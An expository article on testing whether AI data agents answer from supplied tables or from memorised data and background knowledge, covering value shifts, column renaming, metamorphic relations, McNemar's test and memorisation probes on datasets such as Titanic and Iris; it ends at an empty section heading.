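# Testing whether AI agents read their data or recall it: changing the values and renaming the columns

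## How an agent can answer without reading the table

A data agent is a language model that answers questions about data by using tools in several steps. It mostly writes and runs database queries in SQL or programs in Python, then reads the results. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one that OpenAI's staff use across some 70,000 datasets. Given a question in plain English, the agent finds likely tables, drafts a query from their column names and data types, and runs it. If the result has zero rows, probably because of a bad join or filter, the agent looks for the mistake and tries again. It can also query an unfamiliar table directly to see what the table holds. Finally, it writes an answer and states the assumptions behind it.

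*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an agent's work with two simpler tasks. In table question answering, the model answers from a small table in the prompt. In text-to-SQL, the model turns one question into one query over one database. An agent may take hundreds of steps over several databases. Much of the research on reading versus recall uses the simpler tasks, so its results may not hold for agents.

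An agent's routine doesn't guarantee that its answer depends on the data. To see why, it helps to separate a dataset's schema (its tables, column names, data types and links between tables) from its values (whatever the cells hold at the moment). The textbook chapter *The Relational Model* makes the same distinction between a database's structure and its content, which database theorists call an instance. The tests rely on a fact stated in a University at Buffalo lecture slide, *Instances and Schemas*: "One schema may have many instances."

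Consider an invented table, `climate`, whose rounded figures are close to the real ones:

| city | latitude | jan_c | jul_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | 27 | 28 |
| Cairo | 30 | 14 | 29 |
| Rome | 42 | 8 | 25 |
| Moscow | 56 | −7 | 19 |
| Yakutsk | 62 | −38 | 20 |

The question is which city has the largest difference between its January and July mean temperatures. The reference answer, the one that is correct for the supplied data, is Yakutsk, with a difference of 58 degrees.

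### Four routes to Yakutsk

An agent can find the answer by reading the values, and it doesn't have to look at the numbers itself. It can have the database engine run a query that subtracts one temperature column from the other and sorts the rows by the absolute difference. That still counts as reading, because different numbers in the cells would have produced a different answer.

An agent can also answer by recalling the dataset from its training. Suppose the table had circulated for years as an exercise in SQL courses, with the solution printed underneath. A model trained on those pages could reproduce the rows, or just the solution, without opening the file.

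A model that has never seen this table could rely on background knowledge instead. It might know that Yakutsk, in eastern Siberia, is famous for its cold winters. Or it might know that temperatures usually vary more between seasons far from the equator, and pick the city with the highest latitude. A change to the table can block the use of either the specific fact or the general pattern without blocking the other.

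The last route is to follow a memorised procedure, where the agent uses the real numbers but doesn't check whether the method suits them. The usual way to find the largest seasonal gap is to subtract January from July and sort the results from largest to smallest. This works on `climate`, but if Singapore's January figure is missing and has been entered as −99, the same query gives Singapore a gap of 127 degrees and ranks it first. It would also give a negative gap for a city in the southern hemisphere, where July is colder than January. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around this kind of failure, to test whether models are "merely repeating templated analyses". One example asks for the average fare per mile of a set of taxi rides, one of which has a fare of −1.00. The paper treats the correct answer as a function *f(Q, T)* of the question and the table,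 and computes it on the repaired version when the table is damaged. By that rule, the reference answer for `climate` with the −99 in it is still Yakutsk.

On the unaltered table, all four routes lead to the same answer, so a grader that compares only answers scores them the same. Wang and Liu (2026) note in *The Table Says Otherwise* that accuracy on questions about real-world tables can therefore mix reasoning over the table with recall of world knowledge. Asking more questions of the same kind does not help if the routes agree on every question, because each correct answer could still have come from any of them.

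Even an agent that uses the values may be using the wrong ones. Subtracting `latitude` from either `jan_c` or `jul_c` is meaningless, but in both cases the largest difference again belongs to Yakutsk. Yakutsk is at the end of the range in two of the three numeric columns, so almost any mistaken calculation gives the same answer.

An agent can also combine these routes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cleaning or Recalling?* that a model's correct repair of a table error can draw on memory of the benchmark's rows, facts about the entity, a sense of how English words are spelled, and evidence in the table itself. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways memory might help a model with a text. The model might repeat a stored answer without reasoning, or it might reason better because the material is familiar. In the second case the model has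 read its input, but its score still overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar data.

An agent needs background knowledge to work out that `jan_c` probably means a January temperature in Celsius. This knowledge becomes a problem when the agent answers from it instead of reading the values in the table.

### Reading is not yet reasoning

If an agent copied −38 and 20 correctly from the table and then reported their difference as 18, it would have read the data but reasoned badly.

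In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (August 2026), Garnelo and Czarnecki tested separately whether a model can find the answer in a table and whether it can work the answer out by combining columns. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables as text, with no tools, and asked it to predict a class for each row. When the table included a column of the correct classes, the model found and copied it with perfect or near-perfect accuracy, even with 60 columns to search. When it had to combine columns, its accuracy fell as the number of columns grew. From about 16 columns on, it did no better on most datasets than always predicting the most common class.

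A data agent can use a program to combine data, so it may avoid that collapse. But agents can also find the right data and then use it incorrectly. When Ma, Shankar and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, 90% of the wrong answers came from a faulty plan or faulty code rather than from choosing the wrong data. A wrong answer on an altered table is therefore not by itself a sign of recall, because the agent may have read the new values and made a mistake in the calculation.

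### Why recall is a live possibility

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from memorisation, the ability to reproduce that material. A model that cannot recite a single row may still know enough about a dataset to do suspiciously well on it. Public tables are especially likely to be in training data. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) observe in *Elephants Never Forget* that most have a standard CSV version, which is a text file and can end up in training data like any other. Famous tables have also appeared for decades in textbooks, tutorials and code repositories, correct labels included, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. By 2024, GPT-4 could write out the whole of Iris, a classic teaching dataset of flower measurements. *The Illusion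 of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examines five papers that used datasets from the public collections UCI, Kaggle and OpenML, and finds that none of them included a contamination analysis.

### Changing the values, changing the names

To test whether an agent read the table, researchers change the table and check whether the agent's answer changes as it should. They can change the values, or the statistical relations among them, while keeping the schema (a schema-preserving shift), or they can rename the columns and keep the values. In both cases they have to work out the reference answer again, because only some changes should affect it.

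| Change | What happens to `climate` | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped facts | Moscow and Yakutsk exchange temperatures | Moscow |
| Replaced entity names | All five cities get invented names; Yakutsk becomes "Tolvane" | Tolvane |
| Rescaling | Both temperature columns go from Celsius to Fahrenheit | Yakutsk |
| Shuffled columns | Each column gets its own random order; in one draw Cairo ends up with −38 and 25 | Cairo, in that draw |
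| Reversed relation | The pairs of temperatures run the other way, from Singapore (−38, 20) to Yakutsk (27, 28) | Singapore |
| Synonym | `jan_c` becomes `january_mean_celsius` | Yakutsk |
| Abbreviation | `jan_c` becomes `jmt` | Yakutsk |
| Neutral code | The columns become `c1` to `c4` | Yakutsk, given a key to the codes |
| Made-up word | `jan_c` becomes `brenk` | Yakutsk, given a key |
| Names on the wrong columns | `latitude` and `jan_c` trade names | Yakutsk, but see below |

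Swapping facts makes the table contradict what a model is likely to know. Wang and Liu swapped facts in a football database, such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenship. They exchanged categorical values one to one, so that every cell still held a valid entry, and changed linked fields, such as country names and country codes, together. They left the keys that join tables intact. In the swapped `climate`, an agent that still answers Yakutsk has made an original-answer error, meaning that its answer is wrong for the data supplied but would have been right for the original.

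Replacing entity names removes the familiar fact instead of contradicting it. Whether the reference answer changes depends on the question. Tighidet and colleagues call answers that change with the substitution *variant* and answers that don't *invariant*. Here the answer to "Which city?" is variant, while the answer to "How large is the gap?" is invariant, at 58 before and after. However, the `latitude` column is unchanged, so an agent that expects large seasonal temperature swings in the far north can still pick Tolvane without reading the temperatures. New names can also destroy information that the task needs. Yang and colleagues give the example of a film table in which the correct repair for *American Ultra* is its IMDb identifier. Once the film has an invented title and a random identifier, the agent can't work out the identifier from the title.

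Converting both columns from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the ranking of the cities, but a question about the size of the gap would have a new answer, 104.4 degrees instead of 58. If the column is still called `jan_c`, its name is now wrong, so the tester has changed both the values and whether the name matches them.

Shuffling and reversal both change the pattern that links the columns. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffle every column independently, which effectively produces a null dataset with no real associations. If an agent is asked whether seasonal gaps grow with latitude in such a table, the right answer becomes no. Five rows are too few for this test, because a pattern could remain by chance. A lookup question, such as which row has the largest gap, still has a definite answer after shuffling. Reversal leaves a pattern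 as strong as the original but in the opposite direction, so an agent that reads the data should find it easily.

Renaming a column leaves its values unchanged, so the test is simple when the new name is a synonym. Bordt and colleagues changed "BMI" to "Body mass index", and no sensible analyst would change an answer because of that. An abbreviation is a little harder to interpret, and a reader almost has to guess what `jmt` means.

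When columns are renamed with neutral codes, the question may stop making sense. Rewolinski and colleagues use names like `feature1`, and Silvestri and colleagues use names like `f1` and `f2` while also coding the categorical values. If the columns of `climate` are `c1` to `c4`, the word "January" in the question matches nothing in the table. Unless the tester supplies a key or rewords the question, the agent must use background knowledge to guess that a column running from 27 down to −38 holds winter temperatures. A made-up word like `brenk` raises the same problem, although it looks more like a real name. So a fall in accuracy after this kind of renaming may reflect lost information rather than lost recall. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, find that correct names help models predict numbers, most of all when examples are scarce.

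Attaching real names to the wrong columns is the hardest change to score, because the tester must first decide which description of the data to treat as correct. Rewolinski and colleagues permute the existing names but leave the correct descriptions in the accompanying documentation, so a careful analyst can notice the conflict and reach the same conclusion as before. Without that documentation, swapping the names `latitude` and `jan_c` is indistinguishable from swapping the values beneath them. The answer to the original question is Yakutsk under either interpretation, so that question can't show which one the agent used. Asking for the size of the gap works better, because it is 58 degrees by the documentation and 42 by the column names.

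## What each pattern of results implies

To state the predictions of these tests exactly, we can write a dataset as *D* = (*S*, *V*), where *S* is its schema and *V* its values. The reference answer to a question *q* is *g*(*q*, *D*). For the original `climate` table and the question about the largest seasonal gap, it is Yakutsk. The tester can compute *g*, usually by running a carefully checked query, and compare it with the agent's answer.

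Renaming replaces *S* with *S*′ and keeps *V*. The tester also has to carry the new names over into the question, which becomes *q*′, or supply a key. The reference answer then stays the same:

*g*(*q*′, (*S*′, *V*)) = *g*(*q*, (*S*, *V*))

If the answer is a column name, renaming the column also changes the answer. The equation applies only if an agent that reads the data can still tell which column is which.

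A value shift keeps *S* and replaces *V* with *V*′. The tester recomputes the reference answer and normally keeps only the questions for which it has changed:

*g*(*q*, (*S*, *V*′)) ≠ *g*(*q*, (*S*, *V*))

Suppose a question asks which city in a table is coldest, and the test swaps the temperatures of Cairo and Rome. The answer is still Yakutsk, so an agent that recalled it without opening the file would get it right. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the agent read the data or recalled it.

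### Checking one answer against another

Long before language models, programmers faced a version of this problem when they had to test programs without knowing the right output. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking a program's outputs against each other. For example, it is hard to confirm that a path through a large network is the shortest one. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal that from *y* to *x*, so a tester can run the program both ways and compare the results. Likewise, a program that solves a set of equations should give the same solution after a tester swaps two of the equations.

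Testers call such a requirement a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a relation over two or more inputs and their outputs that must hold if the program is correct. A violation reveals a fault, even if nobody knows which output is wrong.

Satisfying the relation proves much less than violating it. *MT-TEQL* (Ma and Wang, 2020) illustrates the idea with the rule sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*). A program that returns zero for every *x* obeys that rule. Similarly, an agent that answers Yakutsk whatever the table contains passes every renaming test. Showing that an agent depends on the values requires shifting them, because renaming can only reveal a dependence on names. Unlike testers of shortest-path programs, testers of data agents can run the correct query on the shifted table, so they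 can check whether each answer is right as well as whether the answers are consistent with each other.

Ma and Wang used metamorphic relations to test text-to-SQL models. They generated 62,430 variants from 1,034 questions, including 11,775 made by renaming a column, for instance from "country" to "location". They renamed only columns that the correct query didn't use, so the query should have stayed the same. This choice makes scoring easy, but the test can't measure how much a model relies on the names of the columns it needs. de Zarzà et al. (2026) extend metamorphic testing to language-model agents, using changes that preserve a problem's meaning.

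### Four versions of one question

Combining the two changes gives a 2×2 design, in which the agent answers each question with original or shifted values and with original or new column names. The table below lists the answers we would expect from each way the agent could reach them. "Old" is the correct answer for the original data, and "new" is the recomputed one. A cue is anything in the input that triggers recall, and "no cue" means that the cue is gone and the agent must answer some other way.

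| How the agent answers | Original values, original names | Shifted values, original names | Original values, new names | Shifted values, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the values | Old | New | Old | New |
| Recalls the dataset, cued by names | Old | Old | No cue | No cue |
| Recalls the dataset, cued by values | Old | No cue | Old | No cue |
| Uses background knowledge, with a key to the new names | Old | Old | Old | Old |
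| Uses background knowledge, without a key | Old | Old | No cue | No cue |
| Follows a memorised procedure that suits the shifted data | Old | New | Old | New |
| Follows a memorised procedure that the shift invalidates | Old | Another wrong answer | Old | Another wrong answer |

The correct sequence of answers is old, new, old, new. An agent that follows a memorised procedure will produce this sequence just as well as one that reads the data carefully, unless the shift in values makes the method invalid.

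Without a key to the renamed columns, recall cued by column names also gives the same results as background knowledge. A key helps to separate the two because it restores the meaning of the columns without restoring their names. Even with a key, background knowledge gives the same four answers as recall cued by the wording of the question.

When the values are shifted but the names are kept, an agent can produce the old answer from either recall or background knowledge. The old answer therefore suggests that the agent didn't use the new values, but doesn't show which of the two it relied on. Replacing the city names would help distinguish them, because the agent could no longer use what it knows about those cities.

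Real agents don't always fit the patterns in the table. An agent that loses its cue for recall may read the data instead and get the answer right. Removing the familiar names could therefore raise accuracy on shifted data for an agent that recalls by name. A small shift may also leave the cue in place. If only Moscow and Yakutsk exchange temperatures, an agent might still recognise the dataset from the other three rows, which are unchanged.

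Bordt and colleagues' 2024 experiments with GPT-4 contain two of these patterns, although the design isn't a clean 2×2 because each version of the data adds changes to the previous one. They first altered a few digits and disguised names and other identifiers, but kept the correct label for each row. Because the labels stayed the same, the test can't produce original-answer errors, and the evidence comes from comparing famous datasets with new ones. Accuracy fell from 96% to 82% on Titanic, a much-copied passenger list, but stayed at 78% on ACS Income, which they derived from a 2022 census survey. This difference is expected if the values cue recall. But accuracy fell by only 4 points on Iris and by 1 point or less on the other three famous datasets.

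The most heavily altered version also put the numbers on a common scale and replaced the column names with `X1`, `X2` and so on. Accuracy fell to 65% on Titanic, and this time it also fell on new datasets, to 57% on ACS Income. GPT-4 showed no sign of having memorised ACS Income, so the better explanation for that drop is that it could no longer use its background knowledge. The new scale may have contributed as much as the new names.

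### A drop of 20 points

In a hypothetical example, an agent answers 100 questions about the original tables, then the same 100 questions about the same tables with shifted values and the original column names.

| | Right on shifted data | Wrong on shifted data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right on original data** | 68 | 22 | 90 |
| **Wrong on original data** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

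Accuracy drops by 20 points, from 90% to 70%. To find out whether chance could explain this, testers can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the items whose result changed. Here the agent lost 22 items and gained 2. If the shift made no difference, each of these 24 items would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

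*p* = 2 × (1 + 24 + 276) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.00004

The three numbers in the bracket count the ways to get zero, one or two gains among 24 items. The 76 items whose result stayed the same don't enter the calculation. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a smaller example. It compares two methods on 20 problems, where one method fixes eight of the other's errors and breaks one correct answer. Only those nine problems count, and *p* is about 0.04.

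With more changed items, an approximation is enough. It divides the squared difference between losses and gains by their sum, which here gives 20² / 24 ≈ 16.7. It then compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact calculation for fewer than 25 changed items and a slightly corrected approximation for 25 or more.

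Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, applied the test to logic puzzles. In one well-known puzzle, the task is to find the fastest three of 25 horses in as few races as possible. The researchers replaced the horses with other animals, such as bunnies, and in another version also changed the numbers. GPT-4 and Claude went from right to wrong on significantly more puzzles than they went from wrong to right. The null hypothesis was that a genuine reasoner would switch equally often in each direction, so the researchers interpreted the result as reliance on familiar words. That inference is stronger when only the animal changes, because a puzzle with 36 animals may be harder than one with 25.

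A value shift raises the same problem. McNemar's test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the 20-point drop, but the shifted tables may have been harder to use, perhaps because they contained ties or looked implausible.

Original-answer errors are more specific evidence of recall than the drop in accuracy. Suppose the agent gave the old answer on 18 of the 22 items it lost. An arithmetic slip or a bad join has no particular tendency to produce the old answer. If every question had five possible answers, as with the five cities, four of them would be wrong. If those four were equally likely, five or six of the 22 errors would match the old answer on average, and the probability of 18 or more matches would be about 4 in 100 million. If only two of the 22 errors had matched, the drop and the result of McNemar's test would be the same, but there would be little sign that the agent was repeating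 old answers.

Mistakes aren't spread evenly across the possible wrong answers, and some lead an agent that reads the changed table back to the original answer. For example, after Moscow and Yakutsk exchange temperatures, an agent that mistakenly subtracts `jul_c` from `latitude` still gets Yakutsk. Testers can guard against this by working out what the most likely faulty queries would return and leaving out items where one of them gives the original answer.

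*MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark of altered arithmetic, changes the rules, shows a model some examples, and counts how often the model gives the answer that would be correct in ordinary arithmetic. Models did this more often than chance would explain. But the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, did it most often when its badly formatted answers were rarest, at 22.4%, down from 64.0%. The count may have risen because the grader could read more of its answers, and not because it was recalling more. A tester should therefore count unreadable answers separately.

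Sorting errors by whether they match the old answer predates today's models. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, edited passages of text so that the correct answer changed. One edited passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, and a model asked whom the country fought still answered Germany. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly before the edit, and divided its later answers into original, substitute and other. From these they calculated a memorisation ratio:

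*M* = original / (original + substitute)

On edited passages, models trained on one set of questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on another set up to 75%. Longpre and colleagues also checked whether people could still answer the questions after the edits. Their graders found the correct answer in 91% of unedited passages, but in only 82% of those where another answer from the same dataset had replaced the original. Some of a model's drop in accuracy on such passages may therefore come from damage the edits did to the text.

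In the invented example, the 90 items that the agent first got right divide into 18 original answers, 68 new ones and 4 others. The ratio leaves out the others, so it is 18 / (18 + 68), or 21%. An agent with 9 original answers, 34 new ones and 47 others would have the same ratio despite doing far worse, so it is better to report all three counts. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio is also uninformative for questions whose original answer the model may never have known.

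Renaming the columns, the other half of the 2×2 design, can narrow the explanation further. Suppose the tester gives the shifted tables new column names, with a key, and the original-answer errors fall from 18 to 3 while accuracy rises from 70% to 84%. The old column names were probably cueing recall, because the correct answers haven't changed and the agent can still use what it knows about the cities. If about 18 such errors remain, the agent is more likely to be using background knowledge or a cue elsewhere, perhaps in the question. The key shouldn't repeat the old column names, or it could also cue recall.

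### Making the comparison fair

Pairing the items makes the test more sensitive. If the scores of 90 and 70 came from two separate sets of 100 questions, the 20-point drop would give a *p* of about 0.0004, roughly ten times larger than in the paired test. Separate sets also wouldn't show which items the agent answered correctly before the change and incorrectly after it.

Repeated runs matter because an agent may answer the same question differently each time. Zheng and colleagues note that this can happen even when a model always picks the most probable next word, because of details of the hardware and software. Running the original tables twice shows how much the results vary. If the second run loses six items and gains six, a loss of 22 and a gain of 2 on the shifted tables clearly differs from ordinary variation between runs. The second run also corrects for luck, since the agent may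 have got some of the 90 items right by accident and would lose a few of those on any rerun.

In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point fall takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real fall. With 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run, one check costs $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide. In experiments with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stopping as soon as the evidence was strong enough cut the number of runs by 78%. Repeated answers to one question still count as one item, so a tester who enters ten of them into McNemar's test as ten items will get a *p* that is much too small.

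The original score must also be high enough for a large drop to be possible. An agent that gets 15 items right on the original data can't lose more than 15, however heavily it relies on recall, so raw drops are a poor way to compare agents. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models as scientific agents and found that those with higher accuracy on undisturbed tasks could lose more when something in the task changed. It helps to report losses as a share of the items the agent originally got right, which in the invented example is 22 of 90, or 24%.

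A small drop in score doesn't prove that the agent read its data either. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) examined why models often keep answering correctly after researchers damage a text. The task was to judge whether a statement follows from a premise. Accuracy held up no better on items whose premises had appeared in a model's pretraining text than on other items. It made more difference whether a simple classifier could solve the item from the statement alone. When researchers removed the premise altogether, OLMo 3 32B lost 18.1 points less on these easy items than on the rest. An agent may likewise keep its score on changed data because the wording of the question gives the answer away.

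Finally, the changes being compared should be equally severe. In `climate`, swapping the temperatures of Moscow and Yakutsk changes four cells, as does swapping those of Cairo and Rome, but only the first swap changes the answer. An agent confused by any implausible table should have trouble with both swaps, while an agent that recalls Yakutsk will fail only when the correct answer becomes Moscow. Items whose answer stays the same are therefore useful as controls.

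Zhang and Guo (2026) applied severity matching in *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*. They made about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions from two mathematics benchmarks and one that requires combining facts from several documents. Some variants reworded the question with a paraphrase or synonyms, and others changed its presentation by reordering it, reformatting it or adding irrelevant text. All the variants were supposed to keep the correct answer, so the study tested consistency, not recall. Across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and agent set-up, rewording changed the agent's answer more often than changes in presentation did, by an average of 18.90 percentage points.

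The gap might have arisen because paraphrases changed the text more than formatting changes did. On a scale of edit distance from 0 to 1, paraphrases averaged 0.480 and formatting changes 0.078. To control for this, Zhang and Guo sorted the variants within each combination into ten bins by edit distance and took equal numbers of paraphrases and formatting changes from each bin. The gap grew slightly, to 19.69 points, and three other measures of severity gave similar results.

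Other checks gave the finding less support. Without the Qwen models, the gap was 11.10 points. When a model from another family wrote the variants, the combinations with the biggest gaps were largely different. When a second model re-judged a sample of the decisions, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations.

Zhang and Guo then tried a model they had kept out of the analysis, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the four combinations where they expected a clear gap, the gap averaged 1.08 points, compared with 13.0 for similar combinations in the original set. The gap was positive in three of the four, which they count as confirming the direction. Their significant pooled result is weak support, because 28 of its 34 combinations come from the original models.

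Results from the held-out model also contradicted two of their earlier claims about how rewording leads an agent to a different answer, and they retracted both. They now propose that the agent's first action stays much the same and its reasoning drifts from the second step onward. They found this pattern in the held-out model's runs, so it still needs to be tested on a model they didn't use to find it.

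## Tests that withhold the data

The most direct way to test whether a model needs a table is to withhold it. A tester who suspects that an agent has memorized `climate` can ask it to write out the rows, or ask about the seasonal gaps without supplying the file. An agent that succeeds has not read the answer from the table, but it may have recalled the dataset, used background knowledge or guessed correctly.

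### Asking for the rows

In an early version of their 2024 study, Bordt and colleagues list several reasons why a model might correctly fill in a missing cell. It may have memorised the row. It may have learned how the dataset's columns relate without memorising the rows, or learned this from other datasets with similar columns. It may also be a good general-purpose predictor. To isolate memorisation, they ask the model for things nobody could work out. The exact values in a real dataset are partly random, so a model can reproduce them consistently only if it has seen them before.

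Bordt and colleagues use four such tests, all based on the dataset's CSV file:

1. In the header test, the model gets the first rows of the file and has to continue it word for word.
2. In the row completion test, it gets several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and has to write the next row exactly.
3. In the feature completion test, it gets one row with a single distinctive value missing, such as a name or a measurement with many decimal places, and has to supply that value.
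4. In the first token test, it again gets consecutive rows, but only has to write the first token (a short piece of text) of the next row. If the rows are in random order, the testers compare its accuracy with that of always giving the most common first token.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all six datasets that were freely available online before 2021. On four of them (Titanic, Iris, Wine and a medical dataset called Diabetes), GPT-4 could also complete rows at random places, so it had memorised more or less the whole file. On the other two, Adult and California Housing, it seemed to have memorised only the opening rows, which people often display in published notebooks. Neither model passed any of the four tests on five datasets that were too new or too restricted to be in the training data. Five open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, had mostly memorised only the opening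 rows of the famous datasets, although several had memorised Iris.

A model can also produce a convincing table that it hasn't memorised. When GPT-3.5 was given only the name of the California Housing dataset and its column names, it wrote rows that weren't copies of real ones, but the correlations between the columns matched those in the real data. An agent that couldn't open this file could therefore invent a substitute that would pass a casual inspection.

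Recall can look like skill at forecasting. In the same study, GPT-4 received 20 days of NASDAQ index values and predicted the next one. Its typical error was 0.07% for 2020, before its training cutoff, and 1.30% for 2022, after the cutoff. Repeating the previous day's value would have given a smaller error in 2022, 1.20%.

Researchers have since tried similar probes on data-cleaning benchmarks and on databases whose schemas they withhold.

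### Four versions of each dataset

A model that can recite a dataset doesn't necessarily use that memory when it works with the data. To find out whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, Bordt and colleagues gave them 20 labelled rows and asked them to predict the label of another row. They presented each dataset in four versions:

- The original version keeps the values as they are in the CSV file, and the prompt names the dataset.
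- The perturbed version has the altered digits and disguised identifiers from the earlier comparison of Titanic and ACS Income. The prompt still names the dataset.
- The task version rewrites the column names and categories without changing their meaning, so that "0" might become "False". It also rounds the numbers, and the prompt no longer names the dataset.
- The statistical version is the most heavily altered one, with codes for both column names and categories.

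The table gives average accuracy in percent on five famous datasets and four new ones. It leaves out a fifth new dataset, Spaceship Titanic, which describes a fictional event.

| Version | GPT-3.5, famous | GPT-4, famous | GPT-3.5, new | GPT-4, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| Perturbed | 82.4 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| Task | 80.8 | 82.8 | 64.8 | 70.3 |
| Statistical | 74.4 | 74.4 | 56.8 | 54.8 |

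GPT-4's accuracy on the famous datasets fell by about 6 points from the original version to the task version, and GPT-3.5's fell by 3. Neither model's accuracy fell on the new datasets. The statistical version lowered accuracy on both the famous and the new datasets, as would be expected when the models can't use background knowledge.

The recall tests and these changes together give stronger evidence than either alone. The recall tests show that a model has memorized the rows, but not that this helps it predict. A fall in accuracy after small changes shows that something about the original presentation mattered, but the model might just be sensitive to formatting. But if formatting were the whole explanation, accuracy should have fallen on the new datasets too.

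GPT-4 beat logistic regression, a standard statistical method, by 17 points on the original Titanic data but by only one point on the task version. Bordt and colleagues remark that without these controls they might have concluded that GPT-4 often beats traditional algorithms.

However, the effect varies widely between datasets. The earlier figures show that changing the digits hurt GPT-4's performance mainly on Titanic. On Wine, most of the drop came only with the task version, which changed the names, the rounding and the prompt together, so it's hard to say which of these changes mattered.

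The Diabetes dataset provides the strongest evidence that a model may not use data it has memorized. GPT-4 could recite random rows of the dataset, including the labels, but it predicted only 74% of the labels correctly, compared with 78% for logistic regression. If it had been looking up the answers, its score should have been close to 100%. Perhaps it didn't look them up because the prompts listed each row as "column = value" pairs, which may not have triggered its memory of a CSV file.

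Adult can be compared more closely with one of the new datasets, ACS Income, which other researchers built to resemble it. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 2 points from the original to the task version of Adult, and by 1 point for ACS Income, so knowing the opening rows of Adult made little visible difference. The other famous datasets differ from the new ones in many ways besides age, and Bordt and colleagues say it would have been better to insert datasets into the training data at random.

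### Recognising a row instead of reciting it

*Evaluating Latent Knowledge of Public Tabular Datasets in Large Language Models* (Silvestri and Silvestri, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions because a model can know a dataset without being able to recite its rows. A completion question hides about a fifth of a row's columns and offers five sets of values to fill the gaps. An existence question shows five complete rows, four with altered values, and the model must pick the real one.

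In a revised version of the framework, each dataset comes in four variants, with 200 questions of each kind per variant:

- The real variant is the original data.
- The resampled variant draws every column independently from its own values. Common values stay common, but the rows no longer exist anywhere.
- The swapped variant replaces each category with another from the same column and turns each numeric column upside down, so that its highest value becomes its lowest.
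- The obfuscated variant keeps the numbers but codes the categories and the column names, and the prompt doesn't name the dataset.

The questions for every variant use the same row positions and columns, so a difference in accuracy between variants isn't due to one variant's questions hiding harder columns.

Random guessing gets 20%. The framework also compares the model with two rules that use only how common each value is. An option *o* gives a value *v* for each hidden column *c*, and its score is

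*S*(*o*) = Σ log *p*(*v* | *c*)

where *p*(*v* | *c*) is roughly the share of the column that has that value. One rule always picks the option with the highest score. The other picks at random, with probabilities proportional to the product of the shares.

Silvestri and Silvestri count a dataset as contaminated for a model if the model does significantly better than guessing on the real variant. By this standard, all six open models they tested, from Mistral-7B to Llama-70B, had prior knowledge of Titanic and Adult. Five had prior knowledge of a dataset of credit-card defaults, and four of Iris. None had prior knowledge of a synthetic dataset generated as a control.

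A model can beat chance without recalling the data, however. One question about Adult hides the age, occupation and capital loss of a man with a professional-school degree who works 67 hours a week. Only one of the five options gives him a professional occupation, and three put him in farming or fishing, so someone who had never heard of the dataset could make a good guess. No model did significantly better on Adult's completion questions than the two rules based on common values. The evidence for Titanic is stronger, since four of the six models significantly beat at least one of the rules.

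The variants help to show what kind of knowledge a model has. These are Llama-70B's scores on completion questions, in percent:

| Dataset | Real | Resampled | Swapped | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 53 | 25 | 12 | 17 |
| Titanic | 57 | 54 | 12 | 28 |
| Adult | 72 | 57 | 23 | 19 |
| Credit | 39 | 23 | 32 | 68 |
| Diabetes | 18 | 18 | 14 | 42 |

On Iris, accuracy fell almost to chance once the real rows were gone, as expected if the model had learned the rows or at least how the measurements go together. On Titanic, accuracy hardly fell. Since no real rows were left to recall, most of the advantage there must have come from having learned which values are common.

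Obfuscation removed most or all of the advantage on Iris, Titanic and Adult but raised the score on the other two datasets. The model can't have used the meaning of the columns there, because it had only codes. It more likely used the visible numbers in a row to help predict the hidden ones, as Silvestri and Silvestri suggest for the credit data, than recognised the numbers, which obfuscation leaves unchanged. If it had recognised them, it should have done so in the real variant of Diabetes too, where it scored 18%. A score that survives obfuscation may therefore come from reasoning about the supplied values, which is what a tester would want to see.

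### Completing published causal graphs

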